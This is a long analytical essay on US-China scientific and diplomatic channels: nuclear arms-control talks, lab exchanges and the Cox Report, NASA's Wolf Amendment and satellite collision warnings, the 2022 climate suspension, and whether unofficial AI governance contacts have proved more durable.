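American scientists had learned the method in talks with the Soviet Union. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Canada, brought together scientists from East and West to discuss weapons and policy. At the Dartmouth Conferences, which began in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, American and Soviet public figures discussed relations between their countries.

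Historians give scientists a secondary role in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. According to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019), they mostly credit President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis. International talks among scientists had clarified how to monitor a ban and eased what Kennedy called "vague fears" about its risks. But Wang's main examples are talks between official delegations in Geneva in 1958 and 1959, so Pugwash deserves only some of the credit. The Dartmouth meetings contributed mainly through their founder, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

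There is a stronger case that unofficial talks contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Moscow at first wanted limits only on offensive missiles. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and government adviser, credited a group led by Paul Doty of Harvard with helping to convince the Soviets that offence and defence were connected, since a country facing a missile shield will build more missiles to get through it. Doty was also a friend and informal adviser of Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the treaty for President Nixon. Panofsky also advised Kissinger, so he was well placed to judge the group's influence but was not a neutral witness.

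### The academies' talks

Panofsky chaired the Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academy of Sciences, which already held private talks with Soviet scientists, and he wanted similar talks with China. He had earned goodwill in Beijing by advising on a new particle accelerator. On 23 May 1988 he met about 30 Chinese specialists there, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. The only other American in the room was a student who took notes.

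Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme, stayed away, but T. D. Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, arranged for him to have lunch with Panofsky the next day. Lee knew Zhu well because China's Nationalist government had sent them both to the United States in 1946 to learn how to make atomic bombs. Zhu then obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, and six Chinese scientists met Panofsky's committee formally in October. They reported every night to Zhu, who suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. This gave the talks a more direct link to the people responsible for the weapons than most unofficial talks have had.

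Private foundations paid for the American committee, which kept the State Department informed. Its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, dates from 1991, and all its members worked for the government. The talks were Track 2 for the Americans but much closer to official business for the Chinese. They apparently lapsed after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, and resumed in California in October 1991.

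Participants credit the talks with helping to bring China into two treaties. Panofsky believed that the talks probably helped persuade Beijing to give up its claim to peaceful nuclear explosions (blasts for civilian purposes such as digging) and to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. Richard Garwin, a committee member who had worked on the American hydrogen bomb, counted China's signature of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 among their achievements. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist whom Panofsky had tried to convince, did turn against peaceful explosions, but he said that his own worries about nuclear pollution had changed his mind.

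China also had stronger reasons to join. In the Foreign Service Journal, Pan reports that Washington made civil nuclear trade conditional on Chinese commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons. China signed the test ban only after a last burst of testing. In 1992 Zhu and his colleagues, who saw a ban coming, persuaded their government to speed up its tests. China held its last test on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium within hours. The scientists' knowledge of arms control abroad therefore helped China improve its warheads as well as sign the treaty.

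Li (2011), a Chinese arms control scholar, partly supports the participants' account. He writes that nuclear dialogues proved important during the test-ban negotiations, but he includes both official and unofficial talks.

The effect on Chinese expertise is easier to see. Zhu helped make arms control physics a branch of applied physics in China and started training students in it. Wang thinks the meetings with Americans prompted this.

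In 2008 the two committees published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in English and Chinese. An agency of the US Energy Department sponsored it. According to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary that the five recognised nuclear powers delivered to a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in 2015 and later revised. This is the best example in the nuclear field of a government text that grew out of an unofficial US-China channel. The National Academies helped write the first glossary, so they are not an independent source, but their claim is plausible because such glossaries are unusual and the official one came second. Neither glossary limits any country's weapons. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams later took a similar approach to AI terms.

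### What the weapons laboratories exchanged

Other contacts directly linked the two countries' weapons laboratories. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes them first-hand. Hecker directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997.

Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged much of the early contact. In the early 1980s he got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the Lop Nur test site, which no Westerner had visited before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for his old colleagues to analyse. In 1990 the site was visited by five more Americans, three of whom had links to American intelligence analysis. Pan reports that information from such visits later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons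 more precisely.

The Americans offered to share what they knew about keeping track of plutonium and enriched uranium. Hecker had seen the Soviet collapse put nuclear material in Russia at risk and wanted to know whether China had the same problem. At a Beijing research institute in March 1994, he found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent". The Chinese had also asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, electronic codes that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authority. The Energy Department refused because it believed the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help.

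The State Department approved a formal exchange programme in July 1994. That October, Hecker and four colleagues visited the headquarters of China's weapons designers in Mianyang, in the south-west. Their hosts spoke frankly, even about Tiananmen. Hecker did not know that the same organisation was conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

He had wanted to start with basic science, to build trust, and move on to the safety of the weapons themselves. The State Department restricted the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 scientists from both countries spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials a complete system for measuring how much nuclear material a site holds, recording where it goes and preventing its theft. The American laboratories supplied sensors,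 computers and software.

The contacts were no longer Track 2 with so much government supervision. Yang had warned Hecker to come either as a scientist, who could deal with the Chinese laboratory directly, or as an official, who had to go through the military, with "no mixing". According to Hecker, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers once the US government took charge.

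### How the Cox Report closed the channel

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee extended its inquiry to spying at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead, and some information about other warheads.

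In January 1999 the Cox committee finished a classified report, which concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next missiles. In March the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at the laboratory. The committee published a version of its report in May.

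Prosecutors accused Lee of moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer, but never charged him with spying. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised to him, and the newspaper admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker regrets the report's effect on the exchanges, but still calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

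Reviewers accepted part of the Cox Report but doubted its most alarming conclusions. American intelligence agencies made their own assessment in April 1999, and an independent panel led by a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, reviewed it. They agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work. But they could not tell how much spying had contributed compared with published research, contact with foreign scientists and China's own efforts, and they had not yet seen it lead to the deployment of a new weapon. That December a group of scholars at Stanford, including Panofsky, the founder of the academies' talks, called the Cox Report's language inflammatory and some of its allegations poorly supported.

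None of this showed that the exchange programme had leaked a warhead design. The informant came forward in 1995, before the programme's first workshop, though after many earlier visits from which China could have learned something. The programme still ended in 1999. After such headlines, it would have been a large political risk for an official to defend inviting Chinese weapons scientists to American laboratories, whatever the evidence about the programme.

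Beijing became more reluctant than Washington to repair the break. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) quoted an American specialist who saw some interest among officials in Washington in restarting the exchanges. She said China had previously demanded an apology for the Cox Report's allegations. Wang reports that in 2017 Beijing still wanted an apology, as well as an acknowledgement that the past cooperation had been legal. The Republican-controlled Congress refused.

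The academies' talks survived the scandal, however, and civilian cooperation recovered. A nuclear security centre that the two governments had planned together opened near Beijing in 2016. The next year, scientists from both countries helped remove bomb-grade uranium from a Chinese-built reactor in Ghana, according to the Pulitzer Center (2017). The scandal permanently ended only the exchange between weapons laboratories, where critics could blame a visitor for any leak. A programme in which American and Chinese AI developers compared their unreleased models would be vulnerable in the same way.

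### The Pacific Forum talks

In 2004 the United States began a new series of talks on nuclear strategy. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for almost all of it, about $5 million over 15 years. The Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, organised most of the meetings with Chinese partners linked to the army and the Foreign Ministry. By 2019 the two sides had held 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii.

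Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, recalls in *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) that the first Beijing meeting had 29 participants and later ones had more than 80. The Americans included former commanders of US nuclear forces. Serving officials from both countries also attended, so the talks were Track 1.5. Officers of China's missile force first attended in the late 2000s and sat silently against the back wall. Some later moved to the table and presented papers.

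*On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020) reports that the two delegations needed four or five years to understand each other's basic terms. To the Chinese, "deterrence" sounded like blackmail. Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons or start an arms race, while the Chinese used it for the whole relationship between the two countries, including American acceptance of China's rise.

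The Chinese delegation raised mutual vulnerability at almost every meeting. This is the condition in which each country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither gains by striking first. The Chinese wanted the US government to accept it openly. Senior Americans replied that it was already a fact, but that no president could say so because allies such as Japan rely on American protection. The two delegations never resolved this disagreement, but each learned why the other could not change its position.

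Santoro and Gromoll judge that China received more information from the talks, but that the United States received information that was harder to get elsewhere, because Beijing publishes so little about its nuclear forces. Both men had taken part for years, Santoro had helped to organise the talks, and the Pentagon agency that paid for them also sponsored the review. Their judgement is still credible because they also say plainly that the talks failed to achieve their main aim.

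Chinese participants told the Americans that Beijing would not seek nuclear parity with the United States and that fears of a "sprint" towards it were unfounded. Those statements look less reassuring now. In 2026 Hecker wrote that China was moving towards being a near-peer of the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. The participants may have described their government's policy correctly at the time, or they may not have known about its plans.

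### A substitute for official talks

The Americans had meant the Pacific Forum talks to lead to official ones. President George W. Bush raised the idea with his Chinese counterpart in 2006, and the two defence ministries held a single seminar in April 2008. China then postponed the next one because of an American arms sale to Taiwan. After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks, but one of them later admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us".

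Beijing expected official talks to bring pressure to reveal more about its forces. A country with a small arsenal has good reason to resist because an enemy that doesn't know how many missiles there are, or where, cannot be sure of destroying them all. Chinese participants eventually also said that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were so successful. The Americans had tried to keep unofficial talks from replacing official ones by reserving a detailed briefing on their 2010 nuclear strategy for an official meeting. The Chinese declined the meeting, probably because they expected to get the information elsewhere.

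An unofficial channel can delay official talks if it gives one government most of what it wants while requiring it to give up less. No one can know whether Beijing would have agreed to official talks without the Pacific Forum series. It might not have, because its worries about secrecy would have remained.

This also helps to explain why years of contact between scientists did not produce agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let China keep its weapons and continue testing them, and China signed the test ban only after finishing the tests it wanted. China also stood to gain nuclear trade. A bilateral limit, however, would have fixed its arsenal at a fraction of the American one. Chinese experts could explain American arguments in Beijing, but the arguments did not change what China stood to gain or lose.

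The US government had warned for several years that it might stop supporting the unofficial talks if official ones did not follow. The Chinese then failed to host the Beijing rounds due in 2018 and 2019, and sent no missile-force officers to Hawaii in May 2019. The Americans suspended the series that year and formally ended it in March 2020, after a final deadline for rescheduling a Beijing meeting passed.

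The Chinese absences may have had other causes. Washington had imposed sanctions on senior Chinese who worked on nuclear policy, and some officers may have had trouble entering the United States. But the Americans could end the series just by withdrawing its funding. The foundation-funded Brookings-Tsinghua talks on military AI continued through the same period.

The experts kept up some contact. Some met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019, and in September 2020 about a dozen from each country held an online workshop to review what the talks had achieved.

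### Shanghai and the suspension of July 2024

American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington on 6 November 2023, more than four years after the last Pacific Forum round and days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The approaching summit is a more likely reason for the timing than anything the experts had done. A senior American official complained of having learned nothing new, and the two delegations issued no joint statement.

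The experts met in person again in March 2024, for two days in a Shanghai hotel. About half a dozen Americans attended, according to Dubai Eye's *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in five years*, a shortened Reuters report. The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part. Hu Side led the Chinese team of 17. He had headed China's weapons laboratory, hosted Hecker in Mianyang and met Panofsky in 1988. When the Americans asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan, the Chinese replied that they were certain of winning without them.

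Years of earlier discussion did not prevent new misunderstandings. In an essay translated by Sinification as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu Chong, of a state think tank in Beijing, wrote that points of past consensus were weakening. A well-known American scholar now said that the United States could accept vulnerability to a few Chinese warheads, but not to dozens or hundreds. To Liu, this suggested that Washington might want to keep the option of a first strike. But China was building more warheads, which gave the Americans a reason to revise their position.

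On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry said it had decided to hold off on a new round of official talks, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The US government had announced four arms packages for the island since the November meeting, worth about $1 billion in total (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). The State Department replied that linking the talks to arms sales would increase the risk of an arms race.

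Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, reports that summaries of the Chinese experts' opinions of the Shanghai meeting went to senior officials and "highly likely" contributed to the suspension. One veteran of the talks told Kulacki's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race was gone. If Kulacki is right, the unofficial channel reached the leadership but discouraged official talks. However, he offers no direct evidence of how the decision was made. Beijing's public explanation may be sufficient, since it had also postponed talks because of Taiwan in 2008.

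### Contact in 2025 and 2026

Unofficial nuclear contact has continued. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own nuclear forces for ways a weapon could go off by accident, by mistake or without authority. This subject is easier than limits on warheads because each country can examine its own systems without showing them to the other. After a first workshop in 2024, NTI (2025) proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers take up the topic officially, perhaps starting with another glossary or a joint statement.

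The experts met again in 2025. According to NTI (2026), they had analysed the subject in more depth by then and wanted to raise the talks to Track 1.5. They also agreed that the security environment had worsened since their last meeting.

The academies' committees are also still working together. They are writing *An English-Chinese Chinese-English Glossary of Cybersecurity Terms*, which the National Academies list as in progress. This time the academies are paying for the work themselves.

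The 2024 suspension did not stop Biden and Xi from making their Lima pledge on AI and nuclear weapons four months later. China's account of the Shenzhen summit includes a plan for "constructive strategic stability," but that phrase alone is weak evidence that Beijing is ready to resume nuclear talks. Participants in the Pacific Forum meetings learned over several years that the Chinese often use "strategic stability" to mean relations as a whole.

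## Space and climate: what happened when official contact was cut

Before Beijing put nuclear talks on hold over Taiwan in 2024, it had suspended climate talks for the same reason in August 2022. It agreed to resume the climate talks just over three months later. In space, the US Congress has restricted direct contact between NASA and China since 2011, and no president has got the restriction lifted. But the law allows exceptions, which the two space agencies have used to keep their spacecraft from colliding.

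### The Wolf Amendment

The restriction is named after Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who also attacked the internet industry forum in 2011. He chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA. In 2010 NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, visited China to explore joint projects, with the Obama White House's support. Wolf objected, partly because of China's human rights record, and in April 2011 he attached the ban to a spending law. According to *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), the dispute was also about who controls foreign policy. The head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held meetings with the Chinese, at a cost of about $3,500, to challenge Congress's authority. Congress responded by cutting his office's budget.

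The 2026 wording of the ban bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds "to participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company (Congressional Record, 2026). NASA also may not pay to host official Chinese visitors at its sites. Congress has to renew the ban in each year's spending law, and so far it always has. A House bill would put the ban in its own statute (PolicyRisk, *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*).

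To obtain an exception, NASA consults the FBI. It then certifies that the contact poses no risk of passing on technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security, and that NASA will not knowingly interact with officials whom the United States has linked directly to human rights violations. At least 30 days before the contact, NASA sends the certification to the congressional committees that control its budget, along with the contact's agenda, main participants, place and time.

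Dan Hart, a former space executive who wants to repeal the amendment, exaggerates when he writes that it makes every joint activity "literally an act of Congress", because Congress does not have to vote on the certification. He is more convincing when he writes that managers have to do extra paperwork and risk a public attack from a member of Congress. Even harmless projects suffered. *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (Kulacki, 2013) reports that in 2011 NASA and China suspended work under a 1997 agreement on geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape and gravity, and that NASA was only resuming it in late 2013.

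The ban also applies outside space, which could matter for the AI dialogue. Michael Kratsios's staff at the White House science office would apparently need a certification to work directly with Chinese officials on AI. The ban does not cover the Treasury, which led the US side in New York. In 2011 the Justice Department advised that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way, and the administration could rely on that opinion. But a 30-day notice period would be far too long for an AI incident channel, and the two governments would do well to settle whether the ban applies before they choose who will staff it.

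### What the ban leaves open

Other American agencies can still deal with China. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has often communicated with Chinese counterparts about weather data and space weather, and a US military unit that tracks objects in orbit warns China about possible collisions. Dean Cheng, a China analyst who defends the amendment in the same debate, cites these contacts as evidence that the amendment is narrow.

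The word "bilaterally" also allows some collaboration. According to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*, an American astronomer may not use NASA money to write a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university, but usually may if a German scientist joins them. The restriction depends on institutional ties rather than nationality, so a Chinese student at an American university can work on a NASA project, but an American with a post at a Chinese university cannot.

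The same opening lets NASA meet Chinese officials at the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. Both countries belong to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which in 2019 adopted voluntary guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities. Their space agencies also belong to the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a technical body that China joined in 1995. In 2018 its members, including NASA and the China National Space Administration, pooled their predictions of when an abandoned Chinese space station would fall to Earth.

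The debris committee's 2002 guidelines on limiting debris became the basis for guidelines that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2007, but committee members cannot make one another comply. Under a long-standing international guideline, used rocket stages should leave low orbits within 25 years. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* reports growing concern about Chinese stages that will stay in orbit longer, some of which have already broken apart or shed debris.

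Experts have also met outside government. From 2014, the US National Academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a forum for young space scientists from both countries. The International Astronautical Congress, a large annual conference, also brings together officials and companies, although they do not always talk to each other. At the 2025 congress in Sydney, the acting head of NASA and the deputy head of China's space agency appeared on the same stage about 45 minutes apart.

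Multilateral bodies are a poor substitute for direct contact between governments. In 2021 China's space station moved twice to avoid satellites from Starlink, the internet network run by the American company SpaceX. One of the satellites was due to pass within a kilometre, according to an analysis in The Space Review. China complained that December in a diplomatic note to the UN. The United States replied through the UN in January 2022, months after the events, that it had seen no significant risk of a collision and that China had never contacted it about the close approaches.

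### Mars orbits and collision warnings

The best-documented exception to the ban concerns Mars. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory runs a programme that checks whether spacecraft orbiting Mars might collide. Each operator supplies a table of where its craft will be. The software calculates how close two orbits come and how many seconds apart the craft will pass that point, and flags any pair that falls below set limits. The system fails if an operator does not share its data.

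China's orbiter Tianwen-1 reached Mars in February 2021, and Beijing published little about its orbit. People familiar with the Mars programme told SpaceNews that this frustrated engineers at the laboratory, especially as the craft kept changing it. NASA and the Chinese space agency then exchanged data. The Chinese agency confirmed working-level meetings from January to March, according to Click2Houston's *US, China consulted on safety as their crafts headed to Mars* (2021). If the first meeting took place in January, NASA should have notified Congress by New Year's Day, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, when US-China relations were very bad.

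As a result of the exchange, a collision-screening log from NASA JPL (2021) listed Tianwen-1 among the active craft at Mars by June. The exchange did not obviously lead to anything broader. Scientists working on NASA's InSight lander had hoped to record the sound and tremors of the Chinese landing that May, but they needed to know when it would happen, and they had said in February that the Wolf Amendment made this information difficult to obtain.

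In 2019 the agencies had also shared data about the landing site of China's Chang'e-4 on the far side of the Moon, according to CGTN's *China and U.S. exchange data on Mars missions* (2021). In late 2023 NASA obtained an exception that let American scientists apply to study Chinese lunar samples. Hart asks whether anyone really thought that receiving Moon rocks could endanger national security.

For years, NASA and China had only crude contact about satellites near Earth. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, described it in Sydney as "emails and dropboxes". When two satellites seemed likely to collide, NASA would tell the Chinese not to maneuver theirs while it moved its own, since the two might steer into each other if both moved. Often nobody replied, and once the Chinese satellite moved anyway, luckily without harm.

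On 1 October 2025 China's space agency warned NASA for the first time that a Chinese and an American satellite might collide. It asked NASA not to move the American satellite and offered to move its own. Space.com's *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* links the message to the large satellite networks both countries are launching and to China's improved ability to track objects in orbit. China may have come to care more about safety, or it may just have more satellites to lose. Nobody credits an unofficial dialogue with the change.

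Companies want the same kind of contact. In Sydney, a manager at the Chinese satellite company GalaxySpace complained that he did not know whom to contact about other operators' satellites. An Amazon executive said his company had contact details for only half of the roughly 1,500 working satellites that pass through its orbits. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, planned to help operators exchange contacts. This is a very modest form of cooperation, but operators need those contacts to send each other warnings.

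### Two countries on the way to the Moon

These exchanges have not brought the two space programmes together. Each country leads its own coalition of states that want to build a base on the Moon. In August 2026 CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) reported that both countries planned to send robotic craft to the lunar south pole by the end of the year. Scientists believe the area contains ice, which astronauts could turn into drinking water, air or rocket fuel.

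Critics of the Wolf Amendment say it pushed China to build its own space station. Cheng replies that Beijing planned the station in 1992, almost 20 years before the ban, which settles that point fairly well. He also argues that cooperation in space follows better relations instead of causing them, since Russia joined the International Space Station only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hart cites the American and Soviet crews who docked in orbit in 1975, but relations between Washington and Moscow had already improved by then.

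Cheng's case for keeping the ban is weaker on safety. The United States and China have both signed a treaty on helping astronauts in distress. Hart points out that a Chinese crew could not supply oxygen to an American astronaut without the right connector and pressure settings. Engineers would have to agree on these years in advance. Cheng objects that the Chinese army staffs much of the country's space programme, so cooperating with the programme means cooperating with the army. That is a good reason to be careful about shared computers or visits to NASA sites, but a weaker reason to keep the design of an oxygen connector secret.

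### The climate suspension of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China announced eight countermeasures, listed in its foreign ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between senior commanders and on defence policy, as well as meetings on safety at sea. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs. AI was not on the list because the two governments had no official AI talks to suspend.

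China suspended climate talks with the US over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, although the visit had nothing to do with climate. A Foreign Ministry spokesman explained that Pelosi had damaged the political foundation of the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *US must bear consequences of climate talks suspension* (2022). By that reasoning, Beijing could suspend talks on any subject, however useful or technical. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, called the decision disappointing. But the spokesman also promised that China would stay active in international work on climate, CGTN (2022) reported, and negotiators from both countries were due to attend the annual UN climate conference three months later.

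### How climate talks resumed

Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had known each other for more than 20 years and had worked together on the 2015 Paris Agreement. They met in November 2022, while the suspension was still in force, at the UN conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, where Xie said that they had stayed in touch informally.

On 14 November Biden and Xi met in Bali, on the eve of the G20 summit, and agreed that senior officials should work together on climate again. Kerry and Xie resumed formal talks in Egypt within days. Xie also appeared at an American-backed meeting on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and said that China had drafted a plan to reduce it. The envoys' friendship probably explains why talks restarted so quickly, but only Xi could end the suspension. The direct military talks cut in the same announcement did not resume for another year, although Track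 2 contacts had been exploring how to restore them.

California was another channel. American states cannot make treaties, but they can sign non-binding agreements on practical work, and California signed one with China's economic planning agency in 2013 and another with its environment ministry in April 2022, a few months before Pelosi's trip. In 2017, days after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, Governor Jerry Brown met Xi in Beijing and signed an agreement on clean technology. Brown later founded a climate institute at Berkeley that worked with an institute at Tsinghua University. This unofficial channel included Xie, who led the Tsinghua institute while he was out of government and would soon negotiate for China again.

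California's carbon market requires large polluters to hold permits for their emissions and lets them trade those permits. California officials discussed this system with Chinese cities and provinces that were building their own. China opened a national market in 2021. California can claim only part of the credit, because the European Union had also advised China and ran a much larger market.

In October 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom met Xi in Beijing and signed several more agreements. In early November Kerry and Xie negotiated for four days at Sunnylands, an estate in the California desert. Their governments published the Sunnylands statement in mid-November, just before Biden and Xi met at Woodside.

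Several items in the statement have a traceable origin.

| Item in the Sunnylands statement | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A working group on climate action in the 2020s | The two governments had promised it in Glasgow in 2021 |
| Support for tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 | G20 leaders had backed the goal in September 2023 |
| A meeting of states, provinces and cities in early 2024 | Probably owed something to California, which hosted it in Berkeley that May |
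| Climate targets for 2035 that cover all greenhouse gases | The clearest new promise from China, whose existing main target covered only carbon dioxide |

The freeze delayed the working group but did not prevent it, because both governments had already approved a text that included the idea. The Sunnylands promise on greenhouse gases also had an effect. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. Sunnylands was not the only influence, since the UN climate conference of December 2023 had encouraged every country to set such targets. Still, China kept to the wording when Washington no longer cared about it.

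### Climate contact under Trump

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, the treaty under which the yearly conferences take place. He did not replace Biden's climate envoy. Kerry and Xie had both left their posts in early 2024, so their friendship no longer offered a way to restore contact.

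China's 2022 suspension of climate talks was easier to reverse than the current break. Both governments still wanted an agreement on climate then, so their presidents could restart talks at a single meeting. The US government now rejects the purpose of the talks. California still has its agreements with China, and Governor Newsom attended the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil, to which the White House sent no senior delegation. He can exchange experience on batteries or air quality but cannot promise that the United States will cut its emissions, and he leaves office in January 2027.

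### Has AI research proved more durable?

Yaqi Li's prize essay in China Focus claims that joint research on AI governance survived a political freeze that climate and arms-control channels did not. Li's examples include the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary and the scientists' statements on AI safety. Li contrasts this research with climate cooperation, which relied on support from presidents and envoys and shrank when Trump withdrew that support.

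The comparison is uneven, because it sets unofficial work on AI against official talks on climate. Comparing like with like gives a different result.

| Subject | Break in official talks | Contact that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | August to November 2022; again since January 2025 | The envoys' messages in 2022; California's agreements |
| Nuclear weapons | Since July 2024, with no announced resumption | Expert workshops on preventing accidental or unauthorised use |
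| AI | May 2024 to September 2026 | The Brookings-Tsinghua talks and the scientists' meetings |

Official talks on AI stopped for more than two years, much longer than the climate talks did in 2022. Unofficial contact continued on all three subjects. Li may still be right that it grew faster on AI. He mentions, for example, a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026 where the American-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI. But he gives no figures for climate or nuclear meetings, and contact in a young field can grow quickly because it starts from almost nothing.

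His first explanation is that both countries share the technical risks of AI, since an unsafe American model could harm people in Shanghai. The risks of climate change are shared even more fully, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms both countries wherever it is emitted. By this reasoning, contact on climate should have been more resilient than contact on AI. AI also has military uses that give each side a reason to hold back.

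He also argues that AI researchers had to work together because no international scientific body assessed AI's risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. This may explain why they started their own meetings, but not why those meetings would survive bad relations. A formal body can help with that by giving scientists a place to meet, and American and Chinese scientists worked together on the climate panel's reports for decades. But governments control who attends, and in February 2025 the Trump administration kept American delegates away from the panel's meeting in Hangzhou. AI has had its own UN scientific panel since early 2026, which Washington opposes.

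Li's last reason is the personal network around Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. He names five people who passed through the centre and now work, or have worked, at places such as Google DeepMind and the British AI Security Institute. Only one of them, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, is based in China, so the network connects Western institutions with each other much better than with Chinese ones. Kerry, Xie and Brown also had a network, which depended on whether its members were in office.

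Funding is a better explanation, and Li mentions it himself. Foundation funding protected the Brookings-Tsinghua talks from the kind of budget decision that ended the Pacific Forum's nuclear series and that Congress uses to restrict NASA. This suggests that AI contacts have lasted because of how their convenors set them up, and that convenors in other fields could set up theirs the same way.

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that may limit that protection. It would bar researchers from using federal grants for work with a wide range of countries, including those the office considers foreign adversaries. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, unlike the Wolf Amendment, the rule would also cover projects with partners from many countries, so adding a German author would no longer help. A political appointee could grant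 exceptions, but a former White House science official expects universities to avoid foreign partners rather than request exceptions.

Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The National Science Foundation, a major funder of American computer science, had planned similar rules but dropped them for now, as van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. If the rule takes effect, foundations could still pay for a dialogue in Geneva or Singapore, but an American professor would need an exception to spend a federal grant on joint safety research with Chinese colleagues. Few foundations could replace that money.
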